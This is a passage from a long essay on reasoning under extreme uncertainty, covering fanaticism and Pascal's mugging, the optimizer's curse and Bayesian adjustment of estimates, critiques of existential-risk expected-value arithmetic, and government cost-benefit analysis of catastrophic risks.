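His stronger arguments concern events we cannot affect. They rely on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose one option saves a life for certain and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of saving an astronomical number. Neither dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least one person and the second is more likely to save billions.

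The total value of an outcome also includes the rest of history, whose value we do not know. The safe option adds one life to the total, so it helps to reach a given level only if the rest of history falls short of that level by no more than one life. If our uncertainty about the rest of history is spread widely enough, with long enough tails, the risky option is more likely than the safe one to bring the total up to any given level. It then dominates the safe option, even for someone who would not consider it better if she knew the value of the rest of history.

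Wilkinson imagines that the uncertainty concerns the ancient Indus Valley. A person who denies fanaticism knows that, whatever archaeologists discovered there, she would judge the risky option no better once she learned of it. Yet until she does the research, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the risky option. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational and that accepting fanaticism is less absurd.

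Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument about distant galaxies, and Russell replies to both arguments. Beckstead and Thomas's argument depends on extending separability to gambles. Russell shows that, when the number of happy lives is all that matters, this form of separability conflicts with stochastic dominance.

Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Two other gambles, X and Y, have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case: 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is clearly better than either. By separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But we can link X and Y to W with one extra coin toss:

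| Extra coin | X creates | Y creates | X and Y together | W in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2W − 1 | 2W | 2W |
| Tails | 2W − 1 | 1 | 2W | 2W |

X and Y each still create 1 life half the time, 3 a quarter of the time, and so on. Yet together they always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, so the two copies cannot be better than X and Y together.

Russell also proves that the general principle behind Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. Under this principle, if you would judge one option no better than another whatever you learned, you should already judge it no better. Restricted versions of both principles do support fanaticism, such as separability limited to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. But most reasons to believe the restricted version are also reasons to believe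 the general one, which is inconsistent with the other assumptions. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

His result does not undermine the earlier argument from separability to proportional value, because the outcomes in that argument were certain. But it means we cannot just assume that separability holds for every gamble and treat what follows as established.

### Ways to refuse the mugger

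The oldest response is to ignore tiny probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. Smith argues that people with limited time cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any usable rule must let them treat a small enough chance as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance should apply to the new threshold, and then to the next, until we may ignore everything. Smith's preferred version also sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite, so it ignores none of them and does not rule out fanaticism.

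Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but that we live only once and not long enough for our gambles to average out. This is a good reason for Pascal to keep his wallet if only his own life is at stake. It is a weaker reason when choices affect others, because gambles can average out across many people, as with the 100 rescue teams.

Another problem with ignoring tiny probabilities is that the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. A half chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability. If we ignored them all, the offer would be worth nothing. To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the extreme best and worst parts of the range, except to break ties. But then a chance of creating 10^80 lives, if it is just below the threshold, is no better than a chance of creating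 one life that is just above it.

A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* notes that discounting small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugging. But it can also make us ignore ordinary precautions. The chance of dying on a short drive is far below 1 in 100,000, and someone who rounded it down to zero would have no reason to wear a seat belt. She could instead consider the risk over a lifetime of driving, but then whether she should wear one depends on how she groups her choices.

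Bounded utility avoids having a threshold. Suppose the dying person maximizes expected utility and values N happy years at N / (N + 100), which never reaches 1. She accepts the devil's first five trades, which give her a 99.501 per cent chance of 100,000 years and an expected utility of 0.994016. The sixth trade would cut her chance to 99.4015 per cent, so even a prize with a utility of 1 would give her an expected utility of only 0.994015. She refuses it however many years the devil offers.

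This policy is consistent and does not require her to ignore anything, but it makes her extremely cautious near the ceiling. Suppose 10^10 happy years takes her almost to the ceiling, and she must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She could prefer the first just to avoid the extra second.

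If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, bounded utility also faces the Egyptology objection. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If it wasn't, the world is already near its ceiling, and further benefits add little value. It could therefore be better to help a few people only if the past was terrible than to give everyone alive a similar benefit. For harms, the function needs a floor, so beyond some point millions more torture victims would make an outcome hardly any worse. That is much harder to accept than a limit on the value of extra happy years.

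Christian Tarsney offers a more permissive theory, in which stochastic dominance is the main requirement and people may otherwise differ in how they treat risk. Someone who ignored the rest of the world could then refuse the mugger, since keeping the wallet is more likely to leave her better off. But as in Wilkinson's argument, uncertainty about the rest of the universe, including planets we will never visit, can make a long shot dominant. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty is great enough to favour the gamble in many choices, even when its chance of success is as low as one in a billion, and probably lower. So under this theory we may refuse only when the odds are longer still.

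A person who finds one of these theories convincing may still doubt it a little. Suppose she thinks utility is probably bounded but gives a 1 per cent chance to a theory on which it has no limit. If she also handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, her overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities from the two theories. That sum has no limit, so she is still a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas note that she could avoid this by following only the theory she thinks most likely, though she would then ignore every other theory, even one that was almost as plausible.

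### Is refusing to pay a form of scope insensitivity?

Most of us would keep our five dollars whether the mugger threatened a million people or 3^^^^3, much as the offers in the bird survey barely changed with the number of birds. If Huemer is right about intuitions that never respond to numbers, our refusal is poor evidence that the number doesn't matter. Beckstead and Thomas see some hope of explaining away the intuition against fanaticism in this way, because we find it hard to comprehend ever larger prizes.

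Wilkinson adds that people handle small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. Many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results suggest that we would feel like ignoring a chance of 1 in 10^16 even if doing so were wrong, but they do not show that it is wrong.

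This creates a problem for Yudkowsky. In the dust-speck case, he tells readers to trust the arithmetic over their reaction to 3^^^3 people. In the mugging, he says it does not feel to him as if 3^^^^3 lives are really at stake, and he follows that feeling. But if our inability to picture such numbers discredits the readers' reaction, it also discredits his. He sees the tension and asks whether he is the one who is wrong. The same problem faces anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion because intuitions about billions are unreliable, but rejects fanaticism because it seems crazy.

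He could answer that the cases differ because the dust specks are certain and the mugger's powers are a guess. Someone can trust multiplication and still doubt that anyone can assign a probability to magic. That is a good reason to refuse an actual mugger, but it does not help with the devil's tickets, where we know the probabilities exactly and accepting all 50,000 trades still seems foolish. He could also say that his refusal survives reflection, but many people who choose the dust specks can say the same.

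The intuition against gambling on tiny probabilities is hard to test with numbers we can picture, because a tiny chance is worth taking only if the prize is enormous. Suppose you could save one person for certain or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 2,000. If you hesitate to gamble, scope insensitivity isn't the reason, because you can picture 2,000 people. But you may just be cautious about risk, and a 1-in-1,000 chance is far higher than the odds that make fanaticism seem absurd.

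The St Petersburg gamble is better evidence that multiplying probabilities by stakes has limits. We can see that something has gone wrong if a gamble is better than every result it could produce, without imagining any large number. Even a person who distrusts all intuitions about huge numbers can use this argument to reject fanaticism. But the arguments against timidity don't depend on picturing large numbers either, so she still has to choose one of the available positions and accept its drawbacks.

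Refusing Pascal's mugger also does little to support scope insensitivity in ordinary decisions. The conservation fund's lobbying campaign had a 5 per cent chance of success, thousands of times higher than a threshold of 1 in 100,000. A utility function could favour the nets only if it levelled off well before 200,000 birds, and refusing the mugger does not require a ceiling that low.

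## When is an explicit estimate less reliable than intuition?

The dying person who trades with the devil knows exactly how likely each ticket is to work, but people making real decisions rarely know the probabilities. When the conservation fund's director compares nets with lobbying, the 5 per cent chance that lobbying will succeed is only somebody's guess. So even someone who fully accepts expected value as the standard has to ask whether people find the best option more often by calculating or by using unaided judgement.

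### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and it may not be. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

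P(X) = (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original calculation would hardly help.

One in a thousand may understate the chance that the report is wrong. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although they know that lives depend on getting them right. An argument with correct arithmetic can still rest on a mistaken theory or apply a good theory through a poor model. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 1 per cent chance of failing,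 the whole argument has about a 3 per cent chance of failing.

This correction matters most for extreme probabilities. It would hardly change an estimate of 10 per cent, but it raises an estimated risk of one in a billion, because almost any mistake would mean that the true figure is higher. For the same reason, it lowers the estimated chance of success of a plan that supposedly cannot fail.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. Nobody can be that confident in the argument behind such an estimate. A second, independent argument helps, because if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But we still have to judge the chance of disaster if our best reasoning has failed, and we can't use that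 reasoning to do it.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Errors in estimates cause further trouble when someone compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. This happens because the highest of many estimates is usually too high by chance.

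Suppose two projects are equally good, and each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, by the same amount. The highest estimate is too high whenever at least one of them is, which happens 75 per cent of the time. With normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten. This average overestimate is smaller if some options really are much better than others, or if the same mistake affects all the estimates.

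*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that if the estimate for each option is right on average, the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the true value of the option chosen because of it. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option, which on average equals that option's true value, and the chosen option can't be worth more than the best one.

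The curse also favours speculative options. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated 30 charities whose true effects varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half had well-grounded estimates, with errors of about 50 lives, and half had speculative ones, with errors of about 200. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Donors who considered only the well-grounded charities, and chose the one with the highest estimate, saved nearly twice as many lives as those who chose the highest estimate overall.

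This result assumes that the speculative charities' true effects vary no more than the others'. If their true effects also varied four times as much, their estimates would need no extra discount. Ranking charities by gut feeling instead does not help. As titotal points out, feelings contain errors too, so the charity that feels best will also tend to disappoint.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends a similar adjustment. It compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the second more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews to each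 beer's real ones, all at the site's average, which was then 3.66. The same method would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

For estimates of how much good a charity does, Karnofsky assumes that both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is e with an error of standard deviation t, then

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²).

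Suppose charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a rough calculation gives 100 for a new charity, with a standard deviation of 10. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives an adjusted estimate of (1 + 1) / (1 + 0.01), or about 2. A donor who thought the calculation optimistic and cut its result by 90 per cent would still have 10, about five times the adjusted estimate. If the error grows in proportion to the claimed value, the adjusted estimate eventually falls as the claimed value rises, which is Karnofsky's reason for refusing Pascal's mugger.

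Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, agreed in a comment that estimates need adjusting, but objected that a normal distribution is the wrong prior for such cases. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* develops this objection. A normal prior makes a charity ten standard deviations above average about 10^22 times less likely than an average one. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones, a difference that would be almost impossible under such a prior.

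The adjusted estimate in Karnofsky's example depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Suppose instead that one charity in 10,000 does 100 units of good per dollar and all the others do 1. This prior has almost the same mean and standard deviation as his, but an estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 now makes the donor practically certain that she has found the rare charity, because an ordinary one would almost never produce that estimate by chance. The adjusted estimate is therefore about 100 instead of 2.

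The distribution of the errors matters just as much. Suppose gross mistakes give one in 100 ordinary charities an estimate of about 100. About 100 ordinary charities then have such an estimate for every rare charity that does, and the adjusted estimate falls back to 2. So Karnofsky's conclusion can hold without his normal prior, but only if gross mistakes are much more common than outstanding charities.

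In practice, nobody knows either number well. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who wrote about the optimizer's curse for LessWrong, called the Bayesian solution "straightforward", but Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) replies that such corrections are often unrealistic. Correcting an estimate also requires more guesses, and it can count the same doubt twice if the estimator had already allowed for it.

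Several readers of Karnofsky's post pointed out that these problems count against a way of estimating expected value, not against expected value as a goal. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now runs the AI company Anthropic, replied that Karnofsky's criticism was still broad. He wrote that expected value may be the right goal, but explicit calculations are so hard to get right that rules of thumb and intuition are often more reliable ways of pursuing it.

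### One chain of reasoning or many

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky later described two ways of using the same evidence. In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at every step of one argument and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several angles and limits the weight she gives to any uncertain argument.

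His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches space settlement. A sequence thinker estimates the value of the research, then cuts it by 95 per cent because the calculation is speculative, by 75 per cent for doubts about the organization, by 80 per cent because experts prefer the vaccines, and by another 95 per cent because charities like the vaccine charity have a better record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but if that estimate was large enough, the sequence thinker still chooses the research. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one reason to choose the research, but chooses the vaccines because the evidence for them is more reliable.

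Karnofsky argues that one badly wrong probability can ruin an estimate that depends on many steps. If someone gives each of an argument's ten conditions a probability of at least 50 per cent, but one should have been 1 in 100,000, the result will be thousands of times too high. He adds that successful forecasters usually combine several models and don't let one dominate. This is useful evidence, but forecasters can also check their methods against results.

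One drawback of cluster thinking is that it deliberately introduces scope insensitivity. Under Karnofsky's rule, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. This makes sense when a huge figure is more likely to come from a mistake than from a huge opportunity, but not when the figure is well established, as when one pond holds ten birds and another a thousand. Karnofsky accepts this, since he says cluster thinking and sequence thinking agree when a calculation is robust enough. He also values sequence thinking for discovering important things that common sense would miss.

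### Three mistakes about extinction

Some of the largest expected values in this debate come from multiplying a small reduction in the risk of human extinction by the number of people who might ever live. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates are often far too high.

He criticizes a calculation by Nick Bostrom. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) would then be worth 100 million lives. But this calculation treats extinction as a single danger, when humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row for all those people to live. To have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving that long, it would need to keep the risk below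 about two in a million per century, whereas many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

People today can do something about the risk in this century but very little about the risk in the distant future. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, we should expect about 4 billion future lives instead of 10^16. Multiplying by the same 10^−8 then gives 40 lives instead of 100 million. Even if the risk is 0.1 per cent per century, the result is only 10,000 lives.

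Thorstad's next criticism is that estimates for one danger ignore all the others. Preventing a pandemic achieves less if something else is likely to wipe out humanity soon afterwards. His example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. With ten billion people alive at a time, a total risk of r per century and a biological risk of b, a 1 per cent cut in b in every century adds about 10^12 × 0.01b / r² years of life. If the spending reduces b only in this century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b / r. The table shows the cost of each year of life for the study's three ways of estimating b:

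| Estimate of biological risk | Original cost | With a total risk of 20% per century | Also assuming the cut lasts one century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Model 2 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Model 3 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

If the total risk is 1 per cent and the reduction in risk lasts one century, Model 3 still gives a cost of $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

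The third mistake is to treat the number of people the Earth or the galaxy could hold as an estimate of how many will be born. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has pictured 5 × 10^16 future people. But demographers expect the population to peak this century and then shrink. If the birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live.

Thorstad's corrections are also long extrapolations. Nobody knows what the birth rate will be in 500 years, and a constant risk of 20 per cent per century is a strong assumption. Preventing extinction now would be much more valuable if, as some argue, we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. But Thorstad does show that plausible changes to a few inputs can reduce the estimate a millionfold.

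### Can a 1 per cent chance rescue the large numbers?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that we should not calculate with only the most likely model. Suppose we give a 99 per cent chance to the model with 4 billion future lives and 1 per cent to Bostrom's 10^16. The expected number of lives is then about 10^14, so Thorstad's correction divides the original estimate by only 100. Chappell argued that to remove the high stakes, one has to show that the optimistic model is vanishingly unlikely, not just probably false.

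Thorstad answered in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that people who use it assign a substantial probability to a bold claim without offering new evidence. Anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^−100. Countless bold claims about the far future contradict one another, so most of them must be extremely improbable.

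He thinks strong versions of the time of perils hypothesis need several such claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries to perhaps a hundred-thousandth of its present level, and that it will stay there for a million years or more. Repeating the gambit also greatly reduces the expected value. If an argument depends on five independent claims and each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 10 billion. Multiplying 10^16 lives by that probability gives an expected value of a million lives.

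Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him, saying he had used 1 per cent to illustrate how expected value works, not as evidence for the time of perils. He added that people reasonably start from different priors, and that Thorstad can't treat his own as the default. David Mathers, a commenter, pointed out that people want to avoid disasters and will probably keep trying to, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols. Another commenter noted that one large positive possibility doesn't determine the expected value, because the sum also includes the ways things could go badly.

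Chappell is right that an unlikely model can account for nearly all of an expected value, just as a small chance of a flawed argument can account for nearly all of a risk. But this makes the probability of that model decisive. At 1 per cent, the optimistic model adds 10^14 lives to the expected value, and at 10^−15 it adds ten. Mathers gives a good reason to consider the time of perils far more probable than the time of carols, but not a way to choose between 1 per cent and one in a million. The explicit calculation therefore depends on a number that people choose largely by intuition.

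### Decisions without precise probabilities

Thorstad also argues that if experts overlooked the three important factors he corrects for, they have probably overlooked others. This adds to what philosophers call cluelessness, our inability to know how our actions will affect the distant future. A driver might run over the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent. We have no reason to expect one more than the other, so we can ignore both. The problem is harder when we have reasons to expect both good and bad effects. For instance, saving lives in poor countries may increase economic growth, which could make societies more stable or bring dangerous technologies sooner.

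One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If the chance that lobbying will succeed is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, lobbying would save between 1,000 and 10,000 birds on average. The nets save 2,000, so neither option is better across the whole range. The director therefore can't choose between them using a rule that requires an option to be better at every probability in the range. If the director instead picks the option with the better worst-case expected result, that option is the nets.

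Ben-Haim prefers a method called robust satisficing. The director decides on the smallest result she would accept, then picks the option whose estimate could be furthest wrong without falling below it. In a simple version,

robustness = (estimate − minimum acceptable result) / typical size of error.

Suppose the estimate for the nets is 2,000 birds with a typical error of 200, and the estimate for lobbying is 10,000 with a typical error of 5,000. If the director would accept as few as 1,500 birds, the nets score 2.5 and lobbying 1.7. If she needs at least 1,800, the nets score 1.0 and lobbying 1.6, so a modest change in her minimum reverses the recommendation. The method doesn't require probabilities, but she still needs some idea of how large the errors are.

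She can't avoid rough estimates by doing nothing either, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about risk management in general. The engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large trials to rely on, but someone still had to decide whether to launch.

### When experience makes intuition reliable

Karnofsky thinks his brain draws on far more information than he could put into a formula, so writing down only what he can justify may make his prior less accurate. He admits that trusting his gut could also be an excuse to believe what he wants. Research on expertise helps distinguish informed intuition from wishful thinking.

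Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studies how experienced professionals decide, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to find where they disagreed. They concluded that whether to trust an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns. Outcomes need not be certain, since good poker players learn which moves tend to work despite the luck involved. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people learn from experience only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback.

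GiveWell's staff meet these conditions in part. Karnofsky reports that the more closely they examined cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unwarranted optimism they found. That experience gives them good reason to distrust an impressive new figure for a health charity, even before they find a mistake in it, but it is a weaker guide to efforts to prevent extinction. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* compares applying it there to seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere and then predicting the color of the first swan you see in the southern hemisphere. You could reasonably expect that swan to be white, but not at odds of a million to one.

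Nobody can learn from repeated human extinctions, and civilization-wide disasters are too rare and too varied to provide much practice. A strong feeling that such an event won't happen is therefore not expert intuition, however experienced the person is in other matters. People who model extinction lack feedback too, so their calculations aren't automatically more reliable. But unlike a hunch, a calculation has explicit assumptions that others can check, which is how Thorstad found the missing background risk.

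These findings concern predictions. A moral intuition, such as the judgement that no number of dust specks could be as bad as torture, has no later outcome to check it against, so the research can't show whether it is reliable. If a lobbyist who has watched dozens of similar campaigns fail has a bad feeling about this one, the conservation fund's director should lower the 5 per cent, perhaps by enough to favour the nets. Her own feeling that 200,000 birds matter hardly more than 2,000 isn't based on such experience, so it gives her no reason to change the number of birds in her calculation.

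## Does cost-benefit analysis serve neglected large-scale harms better than intuition?

Governments regularly choose between saving 2,000 lives and saving 200,000, a choice few households face. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required US agencies to conduct a cost-benefit analysis of major regulations. Analysts list the gains and losses a rule would bring to the people it affects, convert both into dollars and compare the totals. This is the closest public policy comes to "shut up and multiply", and it has a record of several decades.

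### The value of a statistical life

To express deaths in dollars, analysts start from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,370 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, up from $11.8 million for 2021. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies infer such figures mainly from the extra wages in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

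The figure commits an agency in advance to valuing lives in proportion to the number saved. Saving 2,000 lives is worth $27.4 billion and saving 200,000 is worth $2.74 trillion, so b, the measure of sensitivity from the first section, is exactly 1. Intuition can also depend on the size of the group at risk. Dickert and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which people thought it more beneficial to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000. An agency would value either rescue at about $62 billion.

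Scope insensitivity can still affect the value that cost-benefit analysis assigns to a life. In the chlorinated water survey discussed earlier, people were willing to pay only four times as much for a reduction in risk about 600 times as large. A value of life based on the smallest reduction would therefore be about 150 times the value based on the largest. Someone has to choose which value to use before calculating the benefits.

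### Sunstein's case for calculation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who headed the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, defends cost-benefit analysis as a correction for how people think about risk. In *Risk and Reason* (2002), he argues that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so they demand action on whatever was in the news and ignore less dramatic hazards that kill more people. They also neglect probability. In his small experiment with law students, participants would pay far less than ten times as much to remove a cancer risk ten times as large, especially when the description emphasized how painful the cancer was.

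Calculation also makes officials consider side effects. *Uncertainty in the Cost-Effectiveness of Federal Air Quality Regulations* (Krutilla et al., 2015) describes a cut-off beyond which a rule causes more deaths than it prevents, because it diverts money from other ways of reducing risk.

The best-known evidence that governments had been spending inconsistently is a 1995 study in which Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared the cost-effectiveness of more than 500 life-saving measures. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for control of toxins. In a follow-up, Tengs and John Graham calculated that the same money could save about 60,000 more American lives a year if it went to the most cost-effective measures.

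Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, and Frank Ackerman, an economist, later objected that many of the most expensive toxin controls in the data were proposals that no agency had ever implemented. That weakens the claim that the government was wasting money on them. But costs also varied widely within medicine and safety, and it is hard to defend paying many times more to save a year of one person's life than a year of another's without some reason beyond habit.

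### What has no price

In *Priceless* (2004), Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that cost-benefit analysis leaves out whatever analysts cannot price and hides moral choices inside technical ones. When the Environmental Protection Agency assessed limits on arsenic in drinking water, it had no good estimate of what people would pay to avoid a non-fatal bladder cancer. It instead used a figure for chronic bronchitis, which came from interviews at a shopping mall in North Carolina. Readers cannot see that substitution from the final total. Other benefits had no figure, so they added nothing to the total.

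Critics also object to discounting, which counts a benefit for less the later it arrives. In guidance from 2003, the US government tells agencies to use annual rates of 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, preventing 868 deaths a century from now counts the same as preventing one today. At 3 per cent the number is 19, and at 2 per cent it is 7. Discounting makes sense for money, which people can invest in the meantime, but it is much less obvious that a death matters less because it happens later. An official who would refuse to trade 868 future lives for one today may still approve an analysis that uses the 7 per cent rate.

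Sunstein can reply that officials who refuse to price lives still put a price on them whenever they reject a safety measure as too expensive. That is true, and it is a reason to state the price openly. But it doesn't address the complaint about omissions, because a total that covers half the benefits looks complete and can therefore mislead people more than no total.

### Colliders and fat tails

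Catastrophes make the omissions more serious. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner considered a particle accelerator on Long Island that some people feared might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all nearby matter into more of itself. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, under $100,000 for each person then alive, and supposed that the accelerator had a 1-in-10-million chance of causing it each year. The expected cost is

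$600 trillion × 10^−7 = $60 million a year,

a substantial charge against a machine that cost about $600 million to build.

Posner's analysis of a particle accelerator showed that cost-benefit analysis can include extinction, but his estimates of its probability and cost were both extremely uncertain. With his annual probability of one in 10 million, today's population and the Department of Transportation's value per life, the expected cost would be $11 billion a year. With a probability of one in a trillion, it would be about $110,000. Officials can use the calculation to identify what they need to find out, but not to decide whether the accelerator should run.

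The economist Martin Weitzman went further in 2009 with what he called the "dismal theorem", which concerns climate change. Suppose the badness of an outcome is 1/c, where c is the share of present consumption that people have left. Each halving of consumption then makes the outcome twice as bad. Whether the expected badness is finite depends on how fast the probabilities fall, as this invented example shows:

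| Consumption left | Badness | Probability, thin tail | Adds to expected badness | Probability, fat tail | Adds to expected badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 0.25% | 0.02 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 0.001% | 0.00016 | 0.125% | 0.02 |
| All further halvings | | | Total 0.025 | | No limit |

With the fat tail, every halving adds the same amount, as each possible prize does in the St Petersburg gamble. Weitzman argued that climate risk has a fat tail because we have too few observations to know how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If so, society should give up almost anything for slightly more protection, unless somebody sets a limit on how bad the worst case can be. The choice of limit may matter more than everything else in the analysis.

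William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption also implies that we should spend nearly everything we have to avoid a minuscule risk of extinction from an asteroid, which nobody believes. He added that governments can learn and cut emissions faster if warming turns out to be severe. In his own model, catastrophe required a combination of temperatures very sensitive to emissions, very steep damages and a failure to respond.

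Nordhaus argues persuasively that the infinite answer comes from the formula rather than from the climate. But his reply leaves open which finite limit an agency should use, and the answer may still depend on that limit, as Weitzman points out.

### A conventional case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, who both study catastrophic risk, avoid the problem by not counting the loss of humanity's future at all. They ask whether preventing catastrophes would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test for the US government, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their calculation runs as follows:

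1. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the total is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent.
2. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, an average American then has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.
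3. A package of measures, including better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points.
4. That cut would save 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
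5. If all the benefits arrive after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefits to them are worth $517 billion. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefits are $8.05 trillion, about 20 times the cost.

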